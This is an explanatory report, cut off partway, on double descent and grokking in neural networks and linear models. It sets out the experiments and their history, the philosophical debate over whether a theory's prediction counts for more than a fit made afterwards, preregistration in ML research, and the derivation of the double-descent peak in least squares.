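# Grokking and Double Descent: Which Theories Predicted Them and Which Only Fit Them Afterwards

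## What double descent and grokking are

Double descent and grokking are patterns in how machine-learning models perform on data outside their training set. In double descent, the error on such data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model size, the training set or the training time increases. In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples almost perfectly early on, but keeps failing on new examples for a long time before it starts getting them right. Both patterns conflict with the older textbook view that a model that reproduces its training data exactly has learned chance patterns in that data and will do badly on other data. The name "double descent" dates from 2018. Grokking became known in 2021 and 2022 through experiments at OpenAI on small arithmetic tables.

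### Training and test error

A neural network is a formula with many numbers that can be changed, called its weights or parameters. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to improve the network's answers on a set of labelled examples. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch and usually takes many steps.

The loss is the number that training pushes down. For a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, it is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class, which makes a confident mistake far more expensive than a hesitant one. The average over the training examples is the training loss, and the average over examples kept out of training is the test loss. Accuracy just counts right answers. Loss and accuracy can come apart: if a network gets the same photographs wrong as before but grows more confident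 about them, its test loss rises while its test accuracy stays where it was. (This happens in grokking.)

### Double descent

In classical statistics, choosing the number of parameters in a model involves a trade-off. A model with too few parameters cannot express the pattern in the data, so it has high error on both training and test examples. Adding parameters reduces both errors at first, but eventually the model starts fitting quirks of the training sample, and test error rises while training error keeps falling. Test error plotted against the number of parameters therefore forms a U, and the practical advice is to choose a model at the bottom of it.

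The U ends at the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit its training data exactly. A straight line will miss most of ten scattered points on a graph. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, so exactly one such curve passes through all ten points, and it tends to swing wildly between them. With more coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through the points, and some swing much less. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) gives the example of a polynomial of degree 1000, fitted by gradient descent (the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss). The curve still passes through every training point, and it follows the true function quite closely.

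Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the full curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their clearest example is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and frozen, so training sets only the output coefficients. Each frozen unit is a "random feature" of the input. They fitted such networks to 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and varied the number of features. Test error followed the U, then peaked at 10,000 features, one per training image, where the model could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U.

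An ordinary two-layer network, with both layers trained, gave a similar curve. The training set had 4,000 digits and the network had to fit ten outputs for each, so the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or around 50 hidden units. Training from scratch showed double descent but gave noisier results, so below the threshold Belkin and colleagues started each network from the weights of a smaller one. They also found the shape in random forests, but that result is weaker evidence for a single curve than the other two, because the horizontal axis switches partway from the number of leaves per tree to the number of trees.

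None of these models was deep, but a year later Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained a family of ResNet18s, which are 18-layer image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the width of the layers up to the standard 64 and trained every network for 4,000 epochs. They also added label noise by giving each training photograph a 15% chance of a random wrong label, which it kept throughout training. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which the network could just fit the noisy labels, and fell again.

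Label noise makes the peak much easier to see. With clean labels, the peak flattened into a plateau on CIFAR-10, but the ResNets still showed a peak on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

The second descent appears along three axes. One is model size, which can be varied through width, and another is training time. With 20% label noise, a large ResNet18's test error fell, rose and fell again within one training run, and the bump came around the time the network began to fit the training set. For medium-sized networks, which only barely fit the training set by the end, test error fell and then rose. For the smallest networks, it kept falling.

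Along the remaining axis, sample size, more data can make a model worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to translate German into English, and for some model sizes a network trained on 18,000 samples did worse than the same network trained on 4,000. More data moves the threshold towards larger models, so a network that was well past the peak can end up at it. To put all three axes on one scale, they proposed effective model complexity, which is roughly the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit.

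Much of double descent disappears if training stops when test error is lowest. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where test error still peaked at an intermediate model size even with the best early stopping.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, were studying a much smaller kind of problem, filling in the blanks of an arithmetic table. The standard version is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 97 hours, 50 + 60 is 110, and 110 − 97 leaves 13. The experiment goes like this:

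1. Write out every equation a + b = c (mod 97). There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 of them.
2. Replace each number with an arbitrary symbol. The network never receives digits, and nothing in its input indicates that 13 comes after 12.
3. Pick a share of the equations at random for training, and hold back the rest as the test set.
4. Train a small transformer to produce the symbol for c from the symbols for a and b. Power and colleagues used two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each symbol inside the network).

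They ran the same procedure on a dozen or so operations. The run that made grokking famous used division mod 97, not addition. (The two are closely related, because when the numbers are treated only as symbols, division mod 97 is the same puzzle as subtraction mod 96, except for zero.) With half the table used for training, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000.

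For addition itself, the usual reference is Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their step counts look very different:

| | Power and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | division mod 97 | addition mod 113 |
| Share of table used for training | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer layers | 2 | 1 |
| Weight decay | none | 1 |
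| Steps to fit the training set | under 1,000 | about 1,400 |
| Steps to generalise | close to 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |

The grokking delay, the number of steps between fitting and generalising, is therefore nearly a million in one experiment and under ten thousand in the other. One of several differences between the two runs is weight decay, a rule that pulls every weight towards zero during training. At the setting Nanda and colleagues used, each weight loses 0.1% of its value per step, in addition to any change from fitting the data, so a weight with no other updates would halve about every 700 steps. Power and colleagues used the same setting in most of their experiments, but switched it off in the division run to show how late generalisation can begin.

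The two papers differ somewhat on how much weight decay matters. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on their task without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any technique that discourages overfitting), whereas the division run grokked without any. Any theory that treats weight decay as the main cause of grokking has to explain that run.

The original grokking paper also found that models took longer to generalise when they had less training data. When the task was composing rearrangements of five objects and the training set covered around 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of the table increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most of the alternatives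 tested. Mislabelling as many as 1,000 training equations did little harm. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the model never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Power and colleagues also noticed a link to double descent. In the division run, the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell a second time. But they suspected this was a separate phenomenon, because the second descent came so long after the network had fitted its training data and because test accuracy never dipped.

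How long a delay must be to count as grokking is subjective. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that the term is loosely defined, and that researchers tend to call a run more grokking-like when the delay is longer, the training accuracy is closer to perfect, and the final jump is more abrupt.

### Weight norm, initialisation scale, and lazy and rich training

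Explanations of grokking often involve the size of the network's weights. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a network with two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. Initialisation scale is how large the random weights are before training begins. In PyTorch, the software that most of these experiments use, a unit with 100 inputs starts by default with weights spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying all of a network's starting weights by ten makes its initial weight norm ten times larger.

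In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules rather than arithmetic tables. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that this required a greatly inflated initialisation scale, and that studies of such data without this inflation report ordinary learning curves. So grokking can occur on natural data, but there is little evidence that it does so without an inflated initialisation scale.

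A large initialisation can also change the way a network learns. In the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, the weights barely move from where they started, and the network behaves like a linear model. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, write the approximation as

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top (\theta - \theta_0),$$

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θ for the current ones. The gradient term is a fixed list of features of the input x, and training only decides how much of each to use. The frozen-layer model of Belkin and colleagues is an extreme case, since its features cannot change at all.

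In the rich regime, the features change to suit the task. For example, Power and colleagues trained a network on modular addition and plotted its output-layer weights, with one point per symbol. When they connected the points by repeatedly adding 8, they got a recognisable circular number line. The inputs held no information about the symbols' order, so the network must have learned it during training.

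### What was known when

Whether a theory predicted something depends on what its authors could already have read. The dates below are those of first public versions.

- 1989 to 2000: experiments, then theory, then real-world data showed the peak in linear classifiers, as Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, recount. The 1989 curves had sample size on the horizontal axis, which makes that axis the oldest of the three.
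- 1997 to October 2018: four papers credited by Belkin and colleagues observed the passage from too few parameters to more than enough in neural networks.
- December 2018: Belkin and colleagues named double descent and showed it over model size in random-feature models, two-layer networks and random forests.
- August 2019: Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, had an exact formula for the curve in a random-features model.
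- December 2019: Nakkiran and colleagues showed double descent in deep networks, and over training time, which they believed nobody had proposed before. By their own account, a colleague's suggestion to plot test error against model size and epochs together led them to investigate it. In the same month *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) described the sample-size version in a linear model.
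- May 2021: Power and colleagues presented grokking at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, which Wu, Bansal and colleagues organised.
- January 2022: their full paper appeared. From then on, the longer delay with less data, the benefit of weight decay and the second descent in test loss were all public, and a later theory that yields any of them is accounting for a known fact.
- October 2022: Liu and colleagues induced grokking on images, language and molecules.
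- January 2023: Nanda and colleagues published the step counts for addition mod 113.
- October 2023: *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reported grokking in models that are not neural networks.

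## How to tell a prediction from a fit

A theory of grokking published in 2024 cannot have predicted in advance that weight decay helps, because Power and colleagues had reported it two years earlier. But the theorist might have derived the benefit from premises that had nothing to do with grokking, or might have looked at the published curves, tried a dozen quantities and kept the one that matched. The first theory would deserve much more trust than the second, even though both came after the result.

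### Four grades and two other verdicts

A theory can get a result right in four ways. Take the time needed to boil an egg.

- A *forecast* derives a new phenomenon, or a new condition for a known one, before anyone has observed it. A physicist who has never left the coast knows that water boils at a lower temperature in thinner air, and works out that eggs must cook more slowly up a mountain. Then somebody climbs one and tries it.
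- A *held-out test* checks a fitted formula on cases that played no part in setting its constants. A cook times thirty eggs, uses twenty of them to fit a formula linking weight to cooking time, and tries the formula on the other ten.
- An *independent derivation* gets a known observation from premises that nobody adjusted to produce it. Mountain villagers have always known that their eggs cook slowly. The physicist knows it too, but derives it from laboratory measurements of boiling water that involved no eggs.
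- A *fit after the fact* matches results already seen, with no further test. A visitor times an egg in each of three villages, draws a smooth curve through the three points and goes home.

A held-out test is harder when its cases differ more from those used to fit the theory. For example, a formula for the grokking delay might work on new runs of the same network but fail on a new task.

A theory can also imply nothing about a result, as the physicist's theory implies nothing about why fresh eggs are hard to peel, or it can imply the opposite of what happened. For example, a theory that networks grok only under weight decay implies that Power and colleagues' division run should never have generalised, but it did. Each of the six verdicts applies to a theory and a single result, so the same theory can be rated a forecast for one result and a fit for another.

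Sometimes a theorist derives a result without knowing that someone has already observed it. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* counts these cases as predictions because it defines prediction by what the predictor knew. This matters for double descent, where the first curves date from 1989. Deriving the peak in 2018 without having heard of those curves was impressive, but the result already existed, so this report grades it as independent derivation rather than prediction.

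### Why philosophers disagree about prediction

Philosophers call it accommodation when someone builds a theory to fit a known result. They have argued since the 1840s over whether predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating it does.

Whewell thought that predicting a result supports a theory more than fitting it afterwards. He held that true hypotheses foretell new phenomena, even phenomena of different kinds, and that a theory could not get a surprising result right by luck. John Stuart Mill disagreed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts, he wrote that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers cared about them. The economist John Maynard Keynes later sided with Mill but tried to explain why prediction seems to matter. He argued that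 someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, and that this reason supports the hypothesis, while the timing adds no support.

A 1988 thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests that predicting results in advance does earn extra credibility. One person watches 99 coin tosses with no obvious pattern, lists them and predicts the 100th. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. The second person's last prediction seems far more credible, because 99 correct guesses are too unlikely to be luck, so the person must have a method. But Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses alternated between tails and heads. If both people continue that pattern, their predictions seem about equally credible. Lange argues that when the predictions were made mattered in Maher's version only because it was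 evidence that the tosses were connected.

Karl Popper's objection to after-the-fact theorising was about testability. He called a hypothesis ad hoc if someone introduced it to remove one difficulty and nobody could test it in any other way. A notorious example comes from chemists who thought that burning substances released phlogiston. When some substances were found to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

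Popper also wanted the result to be unknown when the theorist built the theory. By that rule, the slow shift in Mercury's orbit counts for less as evidence for general relativity, because astronomers already knew about it. That seems perverse, since on the usual account Einstein did not use the shift to build the theory. Many philosophers therefore replaced Popper's rule with use-novelty, which asks whether the theorist used the data to build the theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, calls this clearly the better way to separate predictions from fits.

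John Worrall, an early defender of use-novelty, worked out what goes wrong when theorists do use the data. A theory usually has a core and some free parameters, which are numbers that the core leaves open. The core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, and the wavelength of each colour is a free parameter. Sodium light shone through two slits makes bright and dark fringes, from which one can calculate its wavelength. The theory then agrees with the fringes, but different fringes would have given a different wavelength. So the fringes support this version of the theory only if there are separate grounds for believing that light is a wave. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, that supports the core as well. In his later work, Worrall judges support by whether the theorist *needed* the data, and in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* he denies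 that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself.

If a formula for the grokking delay takes its constants from existing runs, its agreement with those runs shows only that it fits them. Testing whether it can predict the delay requires held-out runs that weren't used to set the constants.

A claim fitted to data can still be well supported. Deborah Mayo gives the example of a class's average exam score. Anyone who computes it from the scores is bound to get a number that fits them, and the claim is about as well supported as a claim can be. Fitting becomes a problem when people search through many possible claims for one that fits. Mayo also discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. Among that many pairs, some will correlate by chance.

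Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the problem to overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees everything before she starts. If both theories are available and one can score them for fit and simplicity, it makes no difference who predicted what. If one knows only that Penny predicted and Annie accommodated, Penny's theory is the safer bet, because Annie may have fitted the noise. Their score is the Akaike criterion,

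$$\log \Pr(\text{Data} \mid L(M)) - k,$$

where L(M) is the best-fitting version of the model M and k is the number of adjustable parameters.

Double descent complicates the use of k, the number of parameters, because extra parameters can improve predictions past the interpolation threshold. *What is overfitting* (2021) links this puzzle to the prediction debate and notes that it arises only for people who expect simpler models to generalise better. But a formula with five constants fitted to a few dozen training runs is far below that threshold, so the usual worry about overfitting still fully applies.

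Many philosophers now hold what Dellsén calls weak predictivism, the view that successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Dellsén also sees an advantage in accommodation, because someone who built a theory around existing data had no reason to doctor the data to suit the theory.

### The prime-number theory

Jeffares and van der Schaar built a deliberately silly theory to show that a good fit can be weak evidence. They took one published example of double descent and one of grokking, rounded every weight to a whole number and counted the primes. In both cases the count tracked test performance without using the test labels. Their mock explanation was that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data favour prime-valued weights.

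The correlation is real and is averaged over ten runs, but the size of the weights drives it. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a weight below 1.5 never counts. In the grokking example, most weights start close to zero and grow later in training, as test accuracy rises. The double-descent graph has a further flaw, because it shows the *total* number of primes and a bigger network has more weights to count. Primality itself doesn't matter, and counting nonzero multiples of three would probably have worked as well.

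Jeffares and van der Schaar add that even an explanation based on weight size might offer little insight. Their doubt bears on the many serious theories of grokking that involve the weight norm.

It is easy to mistake a fit for a prediction in deep learning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that there are grounds for optimism because researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a network, which makes theories easy to test. These records also give anyone looking for a matching curve an enormous number of candidates.

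The parody is what Jeffares and van der Schaar call a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, an explanation tailored so closely to one phenomenon that it has no reliable implications elsewhere. They contrast it with broad explanatory theories, which concern general matters such as how performance changes with scale, and which include the bias-variance trade-off, the principle behind the classical U. They think double descent is useful mainly because it made people revise that principle. They consider it less useful as a puzzle in its own right, partly because they think such phenomena rarely arise in practice.

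A theory can make correct predictions without being broad. For example, it could correctly forecast a result about modular addition and explain little else. As they note, a complete list of a network's calculations predicts everything the network will do but provides no general understanding. They judge explanations by their usefulness, which they admit is partly subjective.

### Which came first

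A typical paper presents a theory, derives a consequence and describes an experiment that supports it. All three are published together, and the experiment may have come first. Readers have to judge for themselves whether the theory predicted the result or was fitted to it, as the participants in one forum exchange did when they scored rival theories of grokking.

Presenting a late hypothesis as an early one is usually called HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, describe it as a recurrent trend in the field. It need not be dishonest, since hindsight bias can lead people into it without their noticing, as *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out.

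One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions before running the experiment, ideally with the rules for judging them. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend it, and several papers from 2026 use it. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied small language models that learned to follow a girl's name with "she" and then lost the rule later in the same training run. Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be counted as either. The failures included both ranking predictions from their own theory of when a rule survives.

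Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, trained 64 networks to find out whether separately trained solutions become more or less alike as grokking happens. They reported the outcome as undetermined because their code for lining up the units of two networks moved the weights but not the biases (constants added to each unit's input), which changed what the networks computed. But the timestamps on their files show that they registered their main statistic about six hours before training finished.

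*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), which is not about grokking, notes that numerical agreement in a model as small as its own is "easy to obtain after the fact". When its authors registered a prediction for deep networks, it failed in all five runs.

*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that readers can spot poor theorising without preregistration, and that researchers can disclose that a hypothesis came after the results. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes two hypothetical researchers who expect the same method to win. Ann finds that a rival method does better and publishes that result as if she had expected it. Bob keeps adding datasets until he has three on which his favourite wins. Ann misreports what she expected, but Bob's conclusion is more misleading.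 The paper proposes letting researchers reclassify a preregistered study as exploratory.

If a derivation gives a peak at the interpolation threshold with no constants to tune, it hardly matters whether the theory came before or after the observation, because a reader can check the algebra. The timing matters more when somebody picked a quantity because it tracks a curve, since the paper may not mention the candidates they rejected.

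Preregistration can also fail to show that a prediction came before the result, because timestamps on a researcher's own files do not prove that nobody ran the experiment earlier. Howe (2026) timestamps every prediction this way in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* and acknowledges that no third party holds the registrations.

### Forecasting a run and changing the cause

Predicting what one network will do is different from explaining why networks grok. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* that certain oscillations in the learning curve during the first few epochs indicate that a network will grok much later. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a geometric signal that came before grokking in 14 of the 15 runs that grokked on one task. Such signals can save a lot of computing time even if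 they don't cause grokking and nobody knows what does.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one can predict a property of a model by fitting a curve to past runs, without understanding what causes that property. The true theory may not even predict best. Yarkoni (2017), writing about psychology, notes that a biased and implausible model can often predict better than a more realistic one because of overfitting.

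Researchers can test whether a quantity causes an effect or only tracks it by changing the quantity and watching the effect. In Howe's experiments on handwritten digits, the weight norm forecast grokking in ordinary runs. When Howe intervened to hold the norm at values at which ordinary networks never generalise, the same forecaster's median warning time fell to zero, while a probe of the network's content still gave thousands of steps of warning. The norm is still relevant, because Howe got good forecasts under the same interventions by combining the probe with a range of workable norms, but it was a much worse guide than the ordinary runs had suggested.

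The prime-number theory would fail this kind of test. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's answers exactly the same, but it can greatly change the number of primes. It can also change the weight norm, so theories based on the norm have to account for this rescaling.

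An intervention can also support a theory without doing much to separate it from its rivals. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) varied weight decay in networks of about 12,000 parameters learning addition mod 10. The share that grokked was 20% with no decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' account, in which more decay helps until it prevents learning. But weight decay also helps in several rival theories. Choosing between the theories requires changing something on which they differ.

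Li and Sreedhar's interventions could remove the rule but not restore it. As they edited more of the pronouns after girls' names in the training text to count against the rule, it weakened. When they flipped every such pronoun, all three runs lost the rule. They then took text on which models had lost the rule and added supporting examples, at up to three times the density that had preserved it elsewhere. No run recovered it. Changing how often the evidence appears is enough to destroy the rule, but something else must explain why it does not come back.

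## The double-descent peak derived from linear models

Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to scattered points, also has a double-descent peak, and in this case one can derive it by hand. The derivation has no constants to tune and requires only random inputs, noisy labels and a rule for choosing among exact fits.

### Choosing among exact fits

Suppose there are n training examples, each with p features, which might be the age, floor area and so on of a house. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to predict the price. If X is the table of inputs, with n rows and p columns, the labels are

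$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon,$$

where β holds the true weights and ε is noise with variance s². Least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared training errors as small as possible.

When p is below n, only one set of weights does this. When p is above n, infinitely many sets fit the data exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest weight norm. Take a single example with two features, both equal to 1, and a label of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it, including 101 and −99, but the minimum-norm fit is 1 and 1.

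Gradient descent finds this solution if the weights start at zero, even without a penalty on large weights. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give a short proof in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights are always a combination of those inputs. Only one exact fit has this form, and it is the one with the shortest weight vector. In the example, each update changes both weights by the same amount, so they end up equal.

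### Small singular values

The effect of something that barely varies is hard to estimate. If two houses differ by one square metre and their prices contain random errors of about 10,000 euros, the estimated price of a square metre can easily be wrong by 10,000 euros. If they differ by 100 square metres, the same errors shift the estimate by only about 100 euros.

With many features, the singular values of X measure how much the training inputs vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, write the prediction error that noise causes at a new input x as

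$$\sum_{r} \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,(x \cdot v_r)\,(u_r \cdot \varepsilon).$$

Here σ_r is a singular value, v_r is the corresponding direction in feature space, and u_r is the corresponding pattern across the training examples. Each term multiplies the component of the noise along u_r by the component of x along v_r, then divides by σ_r. A singular value of 0.01 therefore magnifies the noise a hundredfold. Directions with a singular value of zero drop out because the minimum-norm solution puts no weight on them.

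The damage comes from singular values that are small but not zero, which appear when p is close to n. With 100 features, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, a typical input has length about 10. The first 49 training examples do not span 51 of the directions, and the part of the 50th example that lies in those directions typically has length about 7. By the 100th example, only one new direction is left, and the example's component in it is a single normal draw, which is usually below 1 in size and sometimes very close to 0. The model may then need a very large weight in that direction to fit the last label exactly. By the 200th example, many inputs have varied in every direction and the small singular values are gone.

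### The formula and some numbers

The same picture gives an exact formula when the inputs are standard normal and the model is correctly specified, meaning that the true rule is linear and uses exactly the p features in the model. For p above n, each training example contributes s² divided by the squared length of its part orthogonal to the other examples. That squared length is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal draws, and its reciprocal averages 1/(p − n − 1). Summing over the n examples gives the second line below, and swapping the roles of examples and features gives the first.

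$$\text{error from noise} = \begin{cases} s^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & \text{for } p < n-1,\\[2ex] s^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & \text{for } p > n+1. \end{cases}$$

For the three values of p in between, the average is infinite. Any one dataset still gives a finite error, but a few have a singular value so close to zero that their errors make the average diverge. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) proved the full result for any finite n and p in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. They credit the half below the threshold to a 1983 paper by Breiman and Freedman.

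The errors below are for 100 examples, noise variance 1 and true weights whose squares sum to 5. They exclude the noise in the test label, which no model can predict.

| Features p | Error from noise | Error from missed signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.45 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.5 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.61 |

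Having twice as many features as examples is about as good a protection against noise as having half as many.

The peak does not depend on the inputs being Gaussian. Holzmüller (2020) proved a lower bound in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* that holds for almost any features, including those from a random deep network with smooth units. At and above the threshold, the error from noise is at least s²n/(p + 1 − n), where s² is the noise variance, n the number of examples and p the number of features. With 100 features and 100 examples, this is 100 times the noise variance, so better features cannot remove the peak from an unregularised fit. The bound assumes that the features are fixed before the fit.

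### Why the largest model need not be best

The third column of the table is the bias, the error that would remain if the labels had no noise. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm weights lie within the n directions that the training inputs span, while the true weights generally extend outside them. On average, n random directions out of p capture a share n/p of the squared length of the true weights, so the fit misses

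$$\|\beta\|^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{p}\right).$$

With 1,000 features and 100 examples, the model misses 90% of the signal. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 5 here, and larger and larger models approach this error. Their weights shrink towards zero, which removes the error from noise but also the signal. The best model past the threshold has about 181 features and an error of 3.5, more than three times the error with 50 features. Hastie and colleagues show that in this simplest setting the lowest error is always below the threshold, whatever the noise level.

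The simplest model also lacks the first descent, since the error from noise grows from the first feature onwards. Comparing its rows is slightly artificial, because adding features to a correctly specified model changes the problem.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu fixed this by keeping the problem the same and hiding some of the features. In their example, the label depends on 100 features, and the model uses a random subset of them to fit 40 training points. Each extra feature now brings in signal that the model had been treating as noise. Their formula, which this time includes the noise in the test label, gives an error of 1.04 with no features. The error rises to infinity around 40 features and then falls to 0.67 with all 100, the lowest point on the curve.

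But in this model, a very large fit gives the lowest error only when nobody knows which features matter. If the features enter in order of importance, and their squared weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the same formula gives an error of about 0.12 with the best 14 features, far below any error past the threshold.

Hastie and colleagues found another case in which larger models do better. If every feature is a noisy reading of the same few hidden variables, extra features help to average out the noise, and with natural settings the error keeps falling as p grows. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) finds that the second descent need not reach the lowest error on the curve. Whether it does depends on how strongly the added noise shrinks the fit. The peak therefore follows from the linear derivation almost unconditionally, but the advantage of very large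 models depends on further assumptions about the data.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Each term in Schaeffer and colleagues' sum has three factors, so the peak should vanish if any one of them does. They tested this on synthetic data and on three real datasets, covering life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes. Plain linear regression had a sharp peak on all of them. They then removed the factors separately:

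- They discarded the singular values of the training inputs below a cutoff.
- They kept only the part of each test input that lay along the leading directions of the training inputs.
- They fitted a linear model to the whole dataset and replaced the real labels with its predictions, so that a perfect linear fit existed.

Each change removed the peak on every dataset. This was expected, because the sum is an identity. The claim that small singular values cluster at the threshold could more easily have failed, because real housing and health records are not Gaussian. Still, the smallest nonzero singular value was lowest near p = n on all three real datasets.

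The last change also shows that any part of the labels that the best linear model cannot reproduce acts as noise, even if it is not random, as with a regular curve. This helps explain why a peak can appear without label noise.

In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) ran a more distant test. They reconstructed maps of sea-surface temperature at 44,219 points from at most 200 sensors, using 100 basic temperature patterns. The sensors correspond to training examples and the patterns to features. They tested all 16 on/off combinations of four design choices, and regularisation removed the spike in error every time. Without regularisation, the spike appeared only when there was a source of error (measurement noise or temperature patterns outside the 100) and the number of sensors was near 100 or sometimes lower. Their formula,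 which has no free parameters, gave the position and height of the spikes. Earlier benchmarks had already shown such a spike, though nobody had discussed it, so Klishin and colleagues derived it independently in a new field but did not forecast it.

### The peak before it had a name

Breiman and Freedman's 1983 formula already goes to infinity as p approaches n, but their analysis stopped at that threshold. Results beyond the threshold came from physics. As Loog and colleagues recount, Vallet, Cailton and Refregier trained minimum-norm linear classifiers on artificial data in 1989 and found the peak as the sample size grew. They also found that regularisation helped. In 1990 Opper and three co-authors proved that, in certain settings with very many features, this classifier improves as soon as the ratio of examples to features moves away from 1 in either direction. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also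 list a 1992 paper by Krogh and Hertz among the forerunners of the curve.

Later writers differ slightly over who found double descent first. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it at least to Opper, while *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) notes that Vallet and colleagues may have been the first to demonstrate it in minimum-norm regression. By Loog and colleagues' dates, Vallet's experiment came a year before Opper's proof, so Opper's result is an independent derivation, for linear classifiers, of a peak that was already known.

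In the same 1990 analysis, the physicists also identified a learner without a peak. They found that the error of a perceptron (a simple linear classifier) falls steadily if training places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The linear support vector machine works in nearly the same way, and Duin and a colleague found no peak for it either in experiments around 1998 to 2000. Their result agreed with the earlier theory, whether or not they had it in mind.

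To turn this into a prediction about deep networks, somebody had to argue that a network with many layers, whose features change during training, would behave like least squares.

### From linear models to networks

Advani and Saxe made that argument in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017), 14 months before the term "double descent" was introduced. The journal version, by Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), came out a year after Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments on deep networks, so it is easy to get the order wrong.

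They began with the test error of a linear model at every moment of training. If λ is a squared singular value, the error from noise along its direction grows towards s²/λ over a time proportional to 1/λ. The directions with the smallest λ therefore add the most error but take the longest to learn, so stopping early removes most of the peak.

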